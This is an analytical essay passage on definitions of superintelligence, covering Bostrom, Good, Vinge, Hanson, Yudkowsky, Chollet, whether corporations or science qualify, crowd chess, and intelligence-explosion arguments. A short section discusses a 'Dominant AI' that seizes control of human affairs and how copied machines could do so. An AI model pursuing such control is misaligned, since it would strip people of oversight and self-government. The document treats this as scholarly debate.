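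Bailey (1998), in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue*, asked how anyone would recognise a strong superintelligence. If its distinguishing insights are beyond human understanding, people could not tell it from a weak one that had "lost its marbles". Nor could they tell what humans will never understand from what they will understand after another two hundred years of science. This is a serious problem for the strong kind, but less so for Bostrom's main definition, because people can often check an answer they could not have found, such as a proof or a working drug. They could therefore see that a machine was far ahead without knowing whether it was better in kind.

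### Becoming superintelligent oneself

Transhumanists wanted to become superintelligent as well as to build superintelligent machines. In his 1998 draft of the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that they tended to want to "become superintelligences themselves", either by gradually improving their brains with drugs, computers and implants or by uploading. The 2003 version attributed this wish to "many transhumanists" and called it a long-term and uncertain goal. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom described people who yearned to surpass "any current human genius" by as much as humans surpass other primates.

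For someone with that ambition, a single person is the natural comparison. People who hope to improve their own minds want to know how far they might surpass their former selves, and then the cleverest people alive. It would be stranger for them to ask whether they could outperform the whole pharmaceutical industry. This may be one reason why people in these circles largely didn't question the individual standard, but it is an interpretation, since Bostrom did not give it as a reason for his wording. It can't be the whole explanation, because Good had used the same comparison for a machine in 1965 without suggesting that he hoped to become superintelligent himself.

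### From the mailing list to wikis and newspapers

LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent subject, still quotes Bostrom's 1997 definition in its wiki entry on superintelligence. The entry, by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, also appears on the related Alignment Forum. It introduces the quotation with a much looser definition, "a being with superhuman intelligence", which doesn't specify how far the being must surpass humans or in which fields.

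The wiki of the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, paraphrases the definition as a system whose performance "vastly exceeds that of any human" across all relevant domains. "Any human" sets the same bar as "the best human brains", because a system that exceeds every human also exceeds the best. But "all relevant domains" changes the definition, because someone has to decide which domains are relevant.

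Newspapers have used the word more loosely. A CNN wire story from August 2025, one of Merriam-Webster's recent examples, described superintelligence as a still-theoretical point when AI would be "smarter than all humans at all knowledge work". This definition makes superintelligence a moment in time and lets AI qualify by any margin. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. Because the test is knowledge work, wisdom and social skills count only as far as some job requires them.

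## Is a company or the scientific community already a superintelligence?

Jamie Taylor told the extropian list that the scientific community was already working towards superintelligence. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and added that companies and the scientific community don't qualify. He granted that they can do things no single person can, but he thought they were "not intellects" and that in many fields they did much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

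If Bostrom's definition fails to exclude companies, superintelligence is at least as old as the first large companies, even though he meant to define something that did not yet exist.

### What makes many parts one intellect?

Bostrom did not define "intellect". This is a problem because he allowed a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers, and a company is a kind of ensemble of networked brains. A definition that excludes companies would still have to allow networked computers to qualify.

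Consciousness can't be what separates a company from a superintelligence, because Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The difference also can't be that a company's parts are themselves minds. Each of the networked computers might also be running a whole mind, and a rule against such parts would exclude the millions of cooperating AI instances that Genewein and colleagues count as one superintelligence.

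Connection speed is a better candidate for what separates a company from a single intellect. Colleagues exchange a few words a second, while roughly two hundred million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain. But speed is a matter of degree, so if a company's staff gradually acquired faster links between their brains, somebody would have to decide when the company had become an intellect.

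In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky proposed judging a system by whether the whole "seems to behave in a coherent goal-directed way" from outside. He wrote that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one.

This test treats computers and people alike, and it gives different results for Bostrom's two examples, companies and the scientific community. A company owns property, signs contracts and can drop one product to pay for another. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. The scientific community looks much less like a single agent, because it has no budget and no head, and its members often pursue rival answers on purpose.

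Even a company only partly qualifies as an intellect. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online guide to AI safety to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes an executive who passes up profit for the firm out of fear of personal legal liability. But the article also notes that individual humans fail the formal conditions for consistently pursuing a goal. It is therefore fair to say that the scientific community is not an intellect, but doubtful whether the same is true of a well-run company.

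### Sending one person to talk

Whether a company can hold a conversation depends on whether an employee's words count as the company's, such as when an employee answers a customer's question by phone. If they do, the company can converse as well as its best talker.

The time limit also matters. Given ten years, the scientific community can run trials of a new drug and publish a review that no single doctor could match, but it can't collectively judge in ten seconds whether the drug works. On Ngo's scale, which fixes the time allowed for a task, it would do very badly at short time limits and very well at long ones.

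Suppose that b(f) is how well a company's best member performs in a field f, and g(f) is how well its members perform by working together. If the company may choose either method, its performance is

c(f) = max(b(f), g(f)),

which is never worse than its best member's. This meets Bostrom's complaint, provided the company knows who its best member is and has one as good as the brain it is up against.

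But his definition of superintelligence requires c(f) ≫ h(f), where h(f) is the performance of the best human anywhere. In conversation, working together hardly helps, so c(f) is just b(f). The spokesperson is one of the humans in the comparison, so b(f) can't exceed h(f). So the company can match the best human but can't be much smarter.

Bostrom's exclusion therefore still holds, but for a slightly different reason from the one he gave. A company is not a superintelligence if there are more than a few fields in which it is no better than a human brain, even if it is worse in none. The number of such fields is a question of fact.

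### Corporations as slow AIs

Some writers use a much weaker standard. In *How to build a superintelligence*, MacIver (2018) stated that "Groups of people are superintelligences", because they reason and can do things significantly beyond any individual. In his view, people have been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years but have rarely bothered to design them properly. His standard requires superiority at only some tasks, so a good quiz team would meet it, while Good and Bostrom had something far more capable in mind.

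The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang compared corporations with AI for another purpose. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross told a congress of hackers in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build machines to maximise one kind of growth above all ethical considerations. Chiang made a similar argument in a BuzzFeed essay, summarised in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech*. He wanted people to worry less about future superintelligent machines than about the remorseless ones they had already made, writing that "we just call them corporations". Both men suspected that technology billionaires who feared AI were really describing their own businesses. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Stross also wanted economists and technologists to use the growth and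 effects of corporations as a template for thinking about AI.

Both arguments are mostly about corporations' goals. A firm could pursue profit unscrupulously and still be rather stupid, so neither argument requires it to outperform the best human at anything.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that corporations resemble future superintelligences, calling both "non-human optimizers" in his Slate Star Codex reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that Facebook's staff all know people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He rejected the inference that fears about AI are therefore absurd, comparing it to concluding that people will never build a fusion power plant because stars work much like one. Some of his readers replied that Chiang was writing about the danger of capitalism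 and had taken no real position on AI, in which case the two men disagreed less than it seemed.

An early forum post, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), comes closer to the question of ability. It too describes corporations as AIs with people for components, but rates them as poor designs because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and are even worse at adding up small correlations. If fifty salespeople each hear one more complaint than usual, the increase may be clear in the total even though none of them notices it. A company can therefore fail to use important information that its employees collectively have.

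### Chollet and the intelligence of civilisation

Humanity as a whole, with its books and machines, is a larger candidate. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has long argued that people, computers and the links between them are gradually forming a "global brain" in which individuals act somewhat like neurons. This idea is close to Vinge's picture of networks that "wake up" together with their users.

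François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave civilisation an even bigger role in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a problem as well as a brain, and that people keep most of their intelligence outside their heads, in writing, tools, institutions and other people. A smart human who grew up in the jungle, he wrote, would be "but a hairless ape".

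In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet said that one person can solve only fairly narrow problems and finds it hard to plan even five or ten years ahead. He said that civilisation solves bigger problems, and that it runs "on a network of brains" and a great deal of infrastructure. He called science "superhuman" and thought it the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, because science produces better computers and instruments, which speed up science.

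Chollet then used science as a test case for a superhuman system that improves itself, and thought its progress was not exploding. He said science uses exponentially more people and money while its output of important discoveries stays about level. He cited the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries from the past century or more and found that the ratings stayed roughly flat over time in every discipline. Chollet attributed this to each field becoming exponentially harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. He expected AI to run into the same difficulty, and concluded that a superhuman AI could not build an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

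Chollet used "superhuman" to mean that science solves bigger problems than any individual can. He did not claim that it beats the best individual in practically every field, so he and Bostrom can both be right about the scientific community. Chollet raises a greater difficulty for the definition, which Bailey had touched on, when he points out that the "best human brain" never works alone. A machine that did what Einstein did would have matched both his brain and the recorded knowledge he drew on. A machine that surpassed every living person might still be a small contributor to a much larger system.

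In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that the argument seemed to rest on the premise that when civilisation has worked hard on any problem, no single agent can get significantly further by itself. He called this obviously false. After three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations. He also denied that the achievements of the cleverest people mark the upper limit of intelligence, since humans have walked on the Moon while even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He did allow for bottlenecks, suggesting that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster.

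AlphaGo Zero refutes the general premise, but it is weaker evidence about science, because the result of a Go game is known as soon as it ends, while a medical researcher may wait years for the result of a trial. The program was also a product of the civilisation it had overtaken at Go. Still, Chollet would need to explain why designing AI differs from Go in a relevant way. Bottlenecks are a reason to expect slower progress, but they don't explain why progress should stop near the level of a single human.

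### Insight that does not add up

People who deny that companies are superintelligences usually admit that companies get a great deal done, so the dispute is over what kind of advantage a group has. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. That is an advantage in volume, and it doesn't give any patient better therapy. A hospital has an advantage in breadth, because it can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can. Neither advantage shows that a group can have better thoughts than its best member.

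Arbital sorts tasks by how well people can divide them up. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft would probably have lost to the world Go champion in 2010, because the rest of its staff could have added little to the play of its strongest player. Engineers can work on the wings and the engines at the same time, whereas choosing a Go move depends on someone's understanding of the whole board. Asking a thousand employees for a move mostly produces many suggestions and no better way of choosing among them.

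Arbital places business strategy nearer to Go than to aircraft design, and adds that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. A company also doesn't think faster than its staff, because when each step of reasoning depends on the one before, a second person has to wait for the first. A machine could avoid both limits, since its makers might run it faster, or build one very large mind instead of adding more small ones that have to communicate.

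AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, makes the same point about science. It calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what Bostrom later named collective superintelligence, and doubts that ten thousand average physicists would have matched Einstein. Nobody has tested this, and people's intuitions differ. The forum post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* disagrees with Yudkowsky and suggests that humans habitually give lone geniuses too much of the credit for science. General relativity fits both views. It may well have needed one very unusual mind, but it also needed the geometry of curved space, which mathematicians had worked out decades earlier for other reasons.

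Another argument against counting companies as superintelligences, which doesn't depend on Einstein, is that they are not "efficient". In Arbital's sense, an agent is efficient if people can't reliably see a better estimate or strategy than the one it uses. A strong chess program is roughly efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that a strange-looking move has a good reason behind it. Few people assume the same about a corporation's decisions. Outsiders often spot a better plan than the one it is following, and sometimes its share price falls as soon as it announces something foolish. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, if companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear power station that humans can imagine simply by writing a good enough contract and paying for it.

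This test is stricter than Bostrom's definition, because a mind could be far ahead of every human overall and still occasionally make a mistake that somebody notices. But if companies were far ahead of the best human strategists, outsiders would notice their mistakes much less often than they do.

### Champions against crowds

Chess offers some direct evidence, because a champion can play against a crowd under fixed rules. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game against "the World", with 24 hours for each move. Anyone could vote on the World's moves, and about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries did. Kasparov won in 62 moves.

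Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that human brains combine badly, because one brain defeated thousands. He blames the slowness of speech as a link between brains. Nielsen (2007), in *Kasparov versus the World*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the World played better than any of its members could have done alone. Kasparov said that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance tipped decisively his way only after move 51. He had also been able to read much of the other side's discussion while he played.

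The average voter was not an impressive player. In one round 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and on other occasions up to 10% went to moves that experts considered obviously bad. The team's coordination came largely from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of its four official advisers. She searched the public forum for good ideas, corresponded with stronger players and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so that people did not waste time on lines already refuted. From move 10 to move 50 the World always played the move she recommended. An earlier crowd, with a different system of coordination, had lost heavily to Anatoly Karpov.

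Yudkowsky compares the crowd with Kasparov, while Nielsen compares it with its own members. Kasparov was not on the World team, so the crowd could fall short of the best player alive and still be stronger than its own best member. Nielsen's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one game. Testing it would have required Krush or one of the grandmasters to play Kasparov alone, with a day for each move.

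The crowd did better against Magnus Carlsen in 2025. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the opposing team cast 508,000 votes over six weeks, had five coaches, and forced a draw after 32 moves. On move five, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Carlsen said that after the opening the voters "didn't give me a single chance". By 2025 free chess programs were far stronger than Carlsen, so if even a few influential voters consulted one, the result is weaker evidence of what people can do together. The table adds two results from Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

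| Year | Single player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | Karpov | An earlier World team | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Kasparov | About 50,000 voters | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Carlsen, aged 11 | Players on a Norwegian newspaper's website | Draw |
| 2014 | Carlsen | Players from Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 players | Anand won |
| 2025 | Carlsen | More than 143,000 players | Draw |

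The crowd won none of the six. Even with plenty of time, a very large group seems to play chess about as well as the best individual, or somewhat worse. For chess, the organisation standard is therefore hardly more demanding than the individual standard, and any extra difficulty comes mainly from the organisation's freedom to recruit the champion.

### Groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and AI Impacts summarises several of the results. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. Even on problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In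 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups were better at a version of twenty questions, although groups of four did no better than pairs.

Most of these comparisons are with a typical individual, which makes groups look cleverer than they are. Suppose that each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, and that everyone recognises the answer on hearing it. The chance that at least one of four people solves it is

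1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 0.59.

The group succeeds almost three times as often as a person working alone because it adopts the answer of the first member to solve the problem, not because its members help each other think. To show that people think better together, an experiment has to compare the group with its best member, as Hu and colleagues did.

Averaging is different, because it can beat every member. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of several people's estimates of a weight was better than individual estimates, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. If people make independent errors with standard deviation s, and also share an error b in the same direction, the expected squared error of the average of n guesses is

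b² + s²/n.

With s = 10 kg and b = 3 kg, one person is typically off by about 10.4 kg and the average of a hundred people by about 3.2 kg. The average of a million people would still be off by 3 kg. Averaging more guesses cancels the errors that differ between people but not the error they share, which is one reason a bigger crowd isn't always much cleverer.

In 2010, in the best-known modern experiment, Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally smarter than others. They gave groups a mix of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, bargaining over limited resources and checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The members' ability to coordinate predicted a group's general performance better than their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. Psychologists have since disputed how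 much of the effect comes from the members' own intelligence. Either way, the experiment compared groups only with other groups, so a group could rank first without outperforming its best member.

None of these experiments comes near the scale of Boeing, where dividing the work matters most. Suppose an airliner takes 5,000 engineers five years, an invented but plausible figure. That is 25,000 years of work, or 625 forty-year careers. A machine that matched the best engineer in every speciality and worked ten times as fast would far outdo any individual, but would still need 2,500 years to design the aircraft alone. Finishing in one year would take 2,500 such machines, coordinating perfectly. In chess, by contrast, a single machine that comfortably beat Carlsen would probably also beat the 143,000 voters.

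## What did the definition do in the singularity debates?

I. J. Good got from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
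4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

The problem is in the move from step 3 to step 4. "Any man" refers to each engineer individually, so the machine is a better designer than any one of them. But a team built it, and a machine can be better than every member of a team without being better than the team. If it is a worse designer than the team that built it, it may be unable to design even its own equal.

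### Four hundred engineers

In a note to his 1997 paper, Bostrom wrote that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip. Suppose a machine can do the work of six of the best engineers. The number is invented, but a machine that productive would surely count as far surpassing the best chip designer alive. Suppose also, generously, that each added designer contributes as much as the last.

If the machine joins the team, it adds 6/400, or 1.5 per cent, to the team's output, so a chip that used to take two years would be ready about eleven days sooner. Working alone, the machine would need 133 years to produce the same chip.

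If the AI's owners make 400 copies of it, the copies do the work of 2,400 engineers and finish the same chip in four months. The table lists this and some other ways to catch up with the team.

| Machine | Engineer-equivalents | Share of the team's output |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, worth six engineers | 6 | 1.5% |
| 67 copies | 402 | About 100% |
| One copy, running 67 times faster | 402 | About 100% |
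| One copy, worth 400 engineers | 400 | 100% |
| 400 copies | 2,400 | 600% |

So Good's argument also needs the premise that people can copy the machine or speed it up, or that its lead over the best individual is enormous. A sympathetic reader could take the "far" in Good's "far surpass" to mean a factor of several hundred. But a machine with that lead already outperforms the team, so in chip design it meets the organisation standard as well as the individual one.

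Bostrom's paper supplies the premise missing from Good's argument. He pointed out that if one AI became eminent in some field, later ones could load its program and perform equally well without repeating the training. The achievements of artificial intellects are therefore "additive in a way that human achievements are not". He also argued that AIs would get faster even if nobody improved their software, because computer speeds were then doubling roughly every eighteen months (Moore's law). At that rate, a single machine that could do the work of six engineers would match 400 in about nine years, even without copying. The gap in Good's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a slower start than to expect no explosion.

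But copies would need hardware, and the United States government had just ordered a supercomputer for $94 million. If each copy needed a machine at that price, 67 copies would cost about $6.3 billion and 400 would cost $37.6 billion, more than the $20 to $30 billion that Bostrom said the world spent on microchip research each year. A faster designer would also still have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory, which cost over $2 billion.

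The assumption of equal returns also matters a lot. If a team's output grew only with the square root of its size, 400 copies would do about 2.4 times the work of the original team, instead of six times.

### The 1998 exchange on Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson organised the first careful public examination of these ideas. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the comments, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the extropians' mailing list in September 1998. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

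Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people had been making under the name "singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that people will create superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is the claim that beyond some point nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom asked whether it would still be a singularity if the first two claims came true but people could make predictions. He called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people didn't talk past each other. He doubted the third claim, because the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, which would shape what it did.

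Bostrom's list helps clarify what a definition of superintelligence can and can't establish. The single machine in the chip example would far outdo every engineer alive, and the company that owned it would get its chips eleven days early. By the individual standard, the machine would be superintelligent in chip design, but there would be no verticality.

Hanson's comment attacked the step from one claim to the other. He thought many people pictured a single engineer whose task was to make himself 1 per cent smarter, and who found the task no harder each time. To put numbers on this, suppose the first improvement takes a year. The next takes 1/1.01 of a year, the one after that 1/1.01², and the total for an endless series is

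1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years.

After 101 years the engineer would be infinitely smart. But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, each one takes a year, and he gets 1 per cent smarter every year for ever. Hanson thought tasks usually do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades, but their designs had also become more difficult, and Moore's law had not accelerated.

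Hanson also denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Vinge had suggested that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't grasp anything abstract, whereas a creature with a general language can follow an explanation of almost anything, given enough detail. Animals had impressive particular skills but little power of abstraction, while the computers of the time had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If he was right, "greater than human" does not refer to a single level of ability, because a mind could be far above people in some respects and below them in others. This is why Bostrom's definition has to mention practically every field.

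Vinge had argued that without superhuman minds progress would eventually stop, because programs would become too complex to improve. Hanson answered that this limit applies to individuals, not to humanity. He wrote that groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone, and manage systems that no individual could. An airliner is clearly such a system. The claim that humanity has no such limit is much bolder, since some large projects fail because nobody can keep track of them.

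Max More came closest to stating the problem with Good's inference. In his comment, he granted that one AI might think much faster than one person, but added that humans could do as well by "parceling out thinking and research tasks" among a community. He expected the world to look much the same with only a few superfast minds, and to improve very rapidly if there were millions working together, though still without a sudden break with the past. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, which are the two quantities multiplied together in the chip example.

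More's reply is strongest for work that people can divide, such as designing the separate parts of a chip. He also expected a superintelligence to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations, and thought that enormous gains in intelligence could take years, decades or even centuries. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." In his later glossary, he wrote that a surge would take only months or years.

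Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely without outside help, since modern projects draw on specialists in so many areas. He guessed that it would need somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy, far more than 400 engineers. The engineers depend on people who grow crystals, build lenses and run power stations. A machine that replaced the engineers would remove one bottleneck but still depend on those other people's work.

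### Clever without being in charge

Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen, questioned a different inference. Vinge's claim that the human era would end seemed to him to depend on a "Dominant AI", which he defined as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant. He thought it far from certain that a superintelligent machine would become one. Very intelligent beings, he argued, may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Nielsen also compared people with bacteria. He wrote that both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the meaning of dominant, and that they can coexist because they mostly live in different niches.

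Feynman is a weak example, because he was one man among many clever people and could not have taken over the United States even if he had wanted to. A machine with a million copies would be in a different position. But Nielsen was right that Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't include power or ambition, so the claim that a machine smarter than every human would control the world needs a separate argument.

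Vinge largely accepted this. He agreed that people had never really dominated bacteria, and suggested that superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory.

Vinge's other replies show how little he wanted the word "singularity" to mean. He reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would be harder to understand than past advances had been. He called verticality a plausible side effect. In a passage that Hanson quoted on the Extropians email list (1998), Vinge said he expected this because people were building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain can, and the speed-up might look vertical to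 humans.

So Vinge did not base his argument on a machine being a better designer than any human. This frustrated Hanson, who had hoped to test a definite concept and argument. He complained on the list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed just to mean "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

Vinge partly conceded Hanson's point about goldfish. He had no decisive argument against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. He now thought it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person, and that its advantage would come from extraordinarily good intuition, produced by a huge number of simpler underlying processes. Such a superhuman would resemble a well-run organisation with an ordinary chief executive.

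He told More that he still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. He also said the whole idea might fail if the effectiveness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power, a possibility he jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Every tenfold increase in computing power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, and large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. He didn't claim this was true, but in mid-September he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very fast takeoff through finely distributed computer systems.

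### Has it happened already?

Damien Sullivan, who had also sent Hanson a comment, drew the opposite conclusion from the power of groups. He argued on the Extropians email list that Western societies could already produce superintelligences, in the form of companies. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A human chief executive makes a company's decisions, he said, but they are based on far more processing than one person could do, and their effects are correspondingly large. As far as superhuman beings and accomplishments went, he wrote, "the Singularity happened already", or was still going on, thanks to language, money, writing and law.

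Vinge recalled a similar remark from a 1982 conference on AI. Someone in his audience had said that a gentle singularity, in which people and machines merge into a global organism, had taken place centuries earlier.

Sullivan's argument depends on the weak standard by which a group is superintelligent if it can do things that no individual can. By that standard, the explosion has already had several centuries to happen, and world output has grown enormously without anything becoming infinite or incomprehensible. Anyone who counts companies as superintelligent therefore has to explain why a further superintelligence should change everything when the existing ones did not. Bostrom's definition excludes companies, so someone using it can still say that the important event lies ahead, but has to show that the new machine will outperform companies, because companies currently design the chips.

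People on the list also discussed whether adding researchers speeds up research. Yudkowsky had published an illustration in which computers as intelligent as people take over improving computers. They double their speed in two years. Because they then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. After six more months, their speed is infinite. Hanson doubted this model, writing that nobody would expect the time between doublings of computer speed to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an introduction to feedback, not as a technical argument, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought.

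Hanson's objection applies fully to the 400 copies in the chip example, because they are just more researchers. It applies less to a sped-up machine, which doesn't have the coordination problems that extra researchers do.

### Adding up all the brains

One machine may be weaker than many people, so another option is to compare all machines with all people. Hal Finney suggested this on the Extropians email list in 1998. He expected total computing power to overtake the total power of human brains within a few decades, and then to exceed it by thousands, millions and billions of times. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor.

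The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a comparison of this kind famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He dated the singularity to 2045, on the ground that the machine intelligence created in that year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and rounded the number of people up to 10¹⁰. Humanity as a whole then performs

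10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power. He assumed that the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so a year's new machines would perform

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second,

a billion times the human total. Kurzweil expected machines to reach parity with humanity in the early 2030s, but he did not think parity would be enough for a singularity.

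Kurzweil compared machines with all of humanity, but his comparison does not quite meet the humanity standard because he counted calculations, not results. He also added up all the machines built in a year, whoever owned them and whatever they were used for, so the total could exceed humanity's without any single intellect being superintelligent.

If a calculation in a machine were worth as much as one in a brain, his 10³⁵ calculations per second would equal 10¹⁹ people, and the 400 chip engineers would hardly matter. If Vinge's joking law were true instead, a billionfold increase in hardware would improve software only three times as much as a thousandfold increase would. His hardware figures can't show which case is right.

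Sullivan had found another weakness in such totals seven years before the book appeared. He pointed out that most of what a brain does is support ordinary human activities, such as seeing, following speech, throwing a ball of paper into a wastebasket and dealing with office politics. He thought it would be more useful to compare the power of an engineer's computers with the thought the engineer could actually give to chip design. This makes the human total smaller, so machines might overtake the relevant part of human thinking well before they overtake all of it. Hanson objected to Finney that growth might still be too slow. Even if computing power set the pace of the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinarily fast by ordinary standards, but he wasn't sure it would be fast enough for Vinge's singularity.

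### One system against an economy

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one AI, starting small, could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding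 and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not made his engineers much faster at engineering, so the tools did little to help them build better ones. He thought the same was true of the chip maker Intel. He guessed that the time between doublings would rise from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and fall to perhaps seventeen if they received sealed ones from ten years in the future. He invited anyone at Intel to correct him. In 1998, Sullivan had considered existing computers more important to chip making. He doubted that engineers could build current chips within two years without the previous generation, and thought they might not be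 able to build them at all.

The result would be very different, Yudkowsky argued, if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, as uploads. His equation for this is

dy/dt = R(y),

where t is calendar time, y is the total time the researchers have experienced, and R(y) is the speed that computers reach after that much research. Suppose speed doubles with every eighteen months of experienced time. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to 36 months, by which time the speed has passed every limit. Yudkowsky did not think this could literally happen, since physics would get in the way, and he said that the scenario was not at all realistic. He used it to show how much stronger the feedback is when researchers run on their own products than when they merely use them.

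The size of the team doesn't affect this calculation, because he speeds up everyone. In his scenario, the engineers and everyone else on the planet run on the new chips, and robots keep pace with them. That answers the objection about 400 engineers, but only by assuming far more than Good, who started with one machine.

Yudkowsky's main point was that this was the dull case, because its minds were only faster. He argued that more minds, faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds all have different effects. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one.

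If so, "engineer-equivalents" are a crude unit, and the chip example could mislead in either direction. Four hundred copies might get in one another's way. A single machine of a better design might also find something that no number of engineers could find, so calling it "worth six engineers" would make no sense. The example assumes that the machine is better at the same kind of work, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether a smarter machine would be like that.

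Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs would share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs would represent even an apple in incompatible ways, so each would find it easier to learn for itself than to import another's knowledge. He concluded that improvements would build up inside one system. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always begin in incompatible versions and then settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups who can pool their improvements. Bostrom's observation about copying suggests that both could be right about different cases, because identical copies of one AI can share everything they learn even if AIs of rival designs can't share anything. A large enough set of copies would be the kind of community Hanson thought necessary, but it would belong to a single project.

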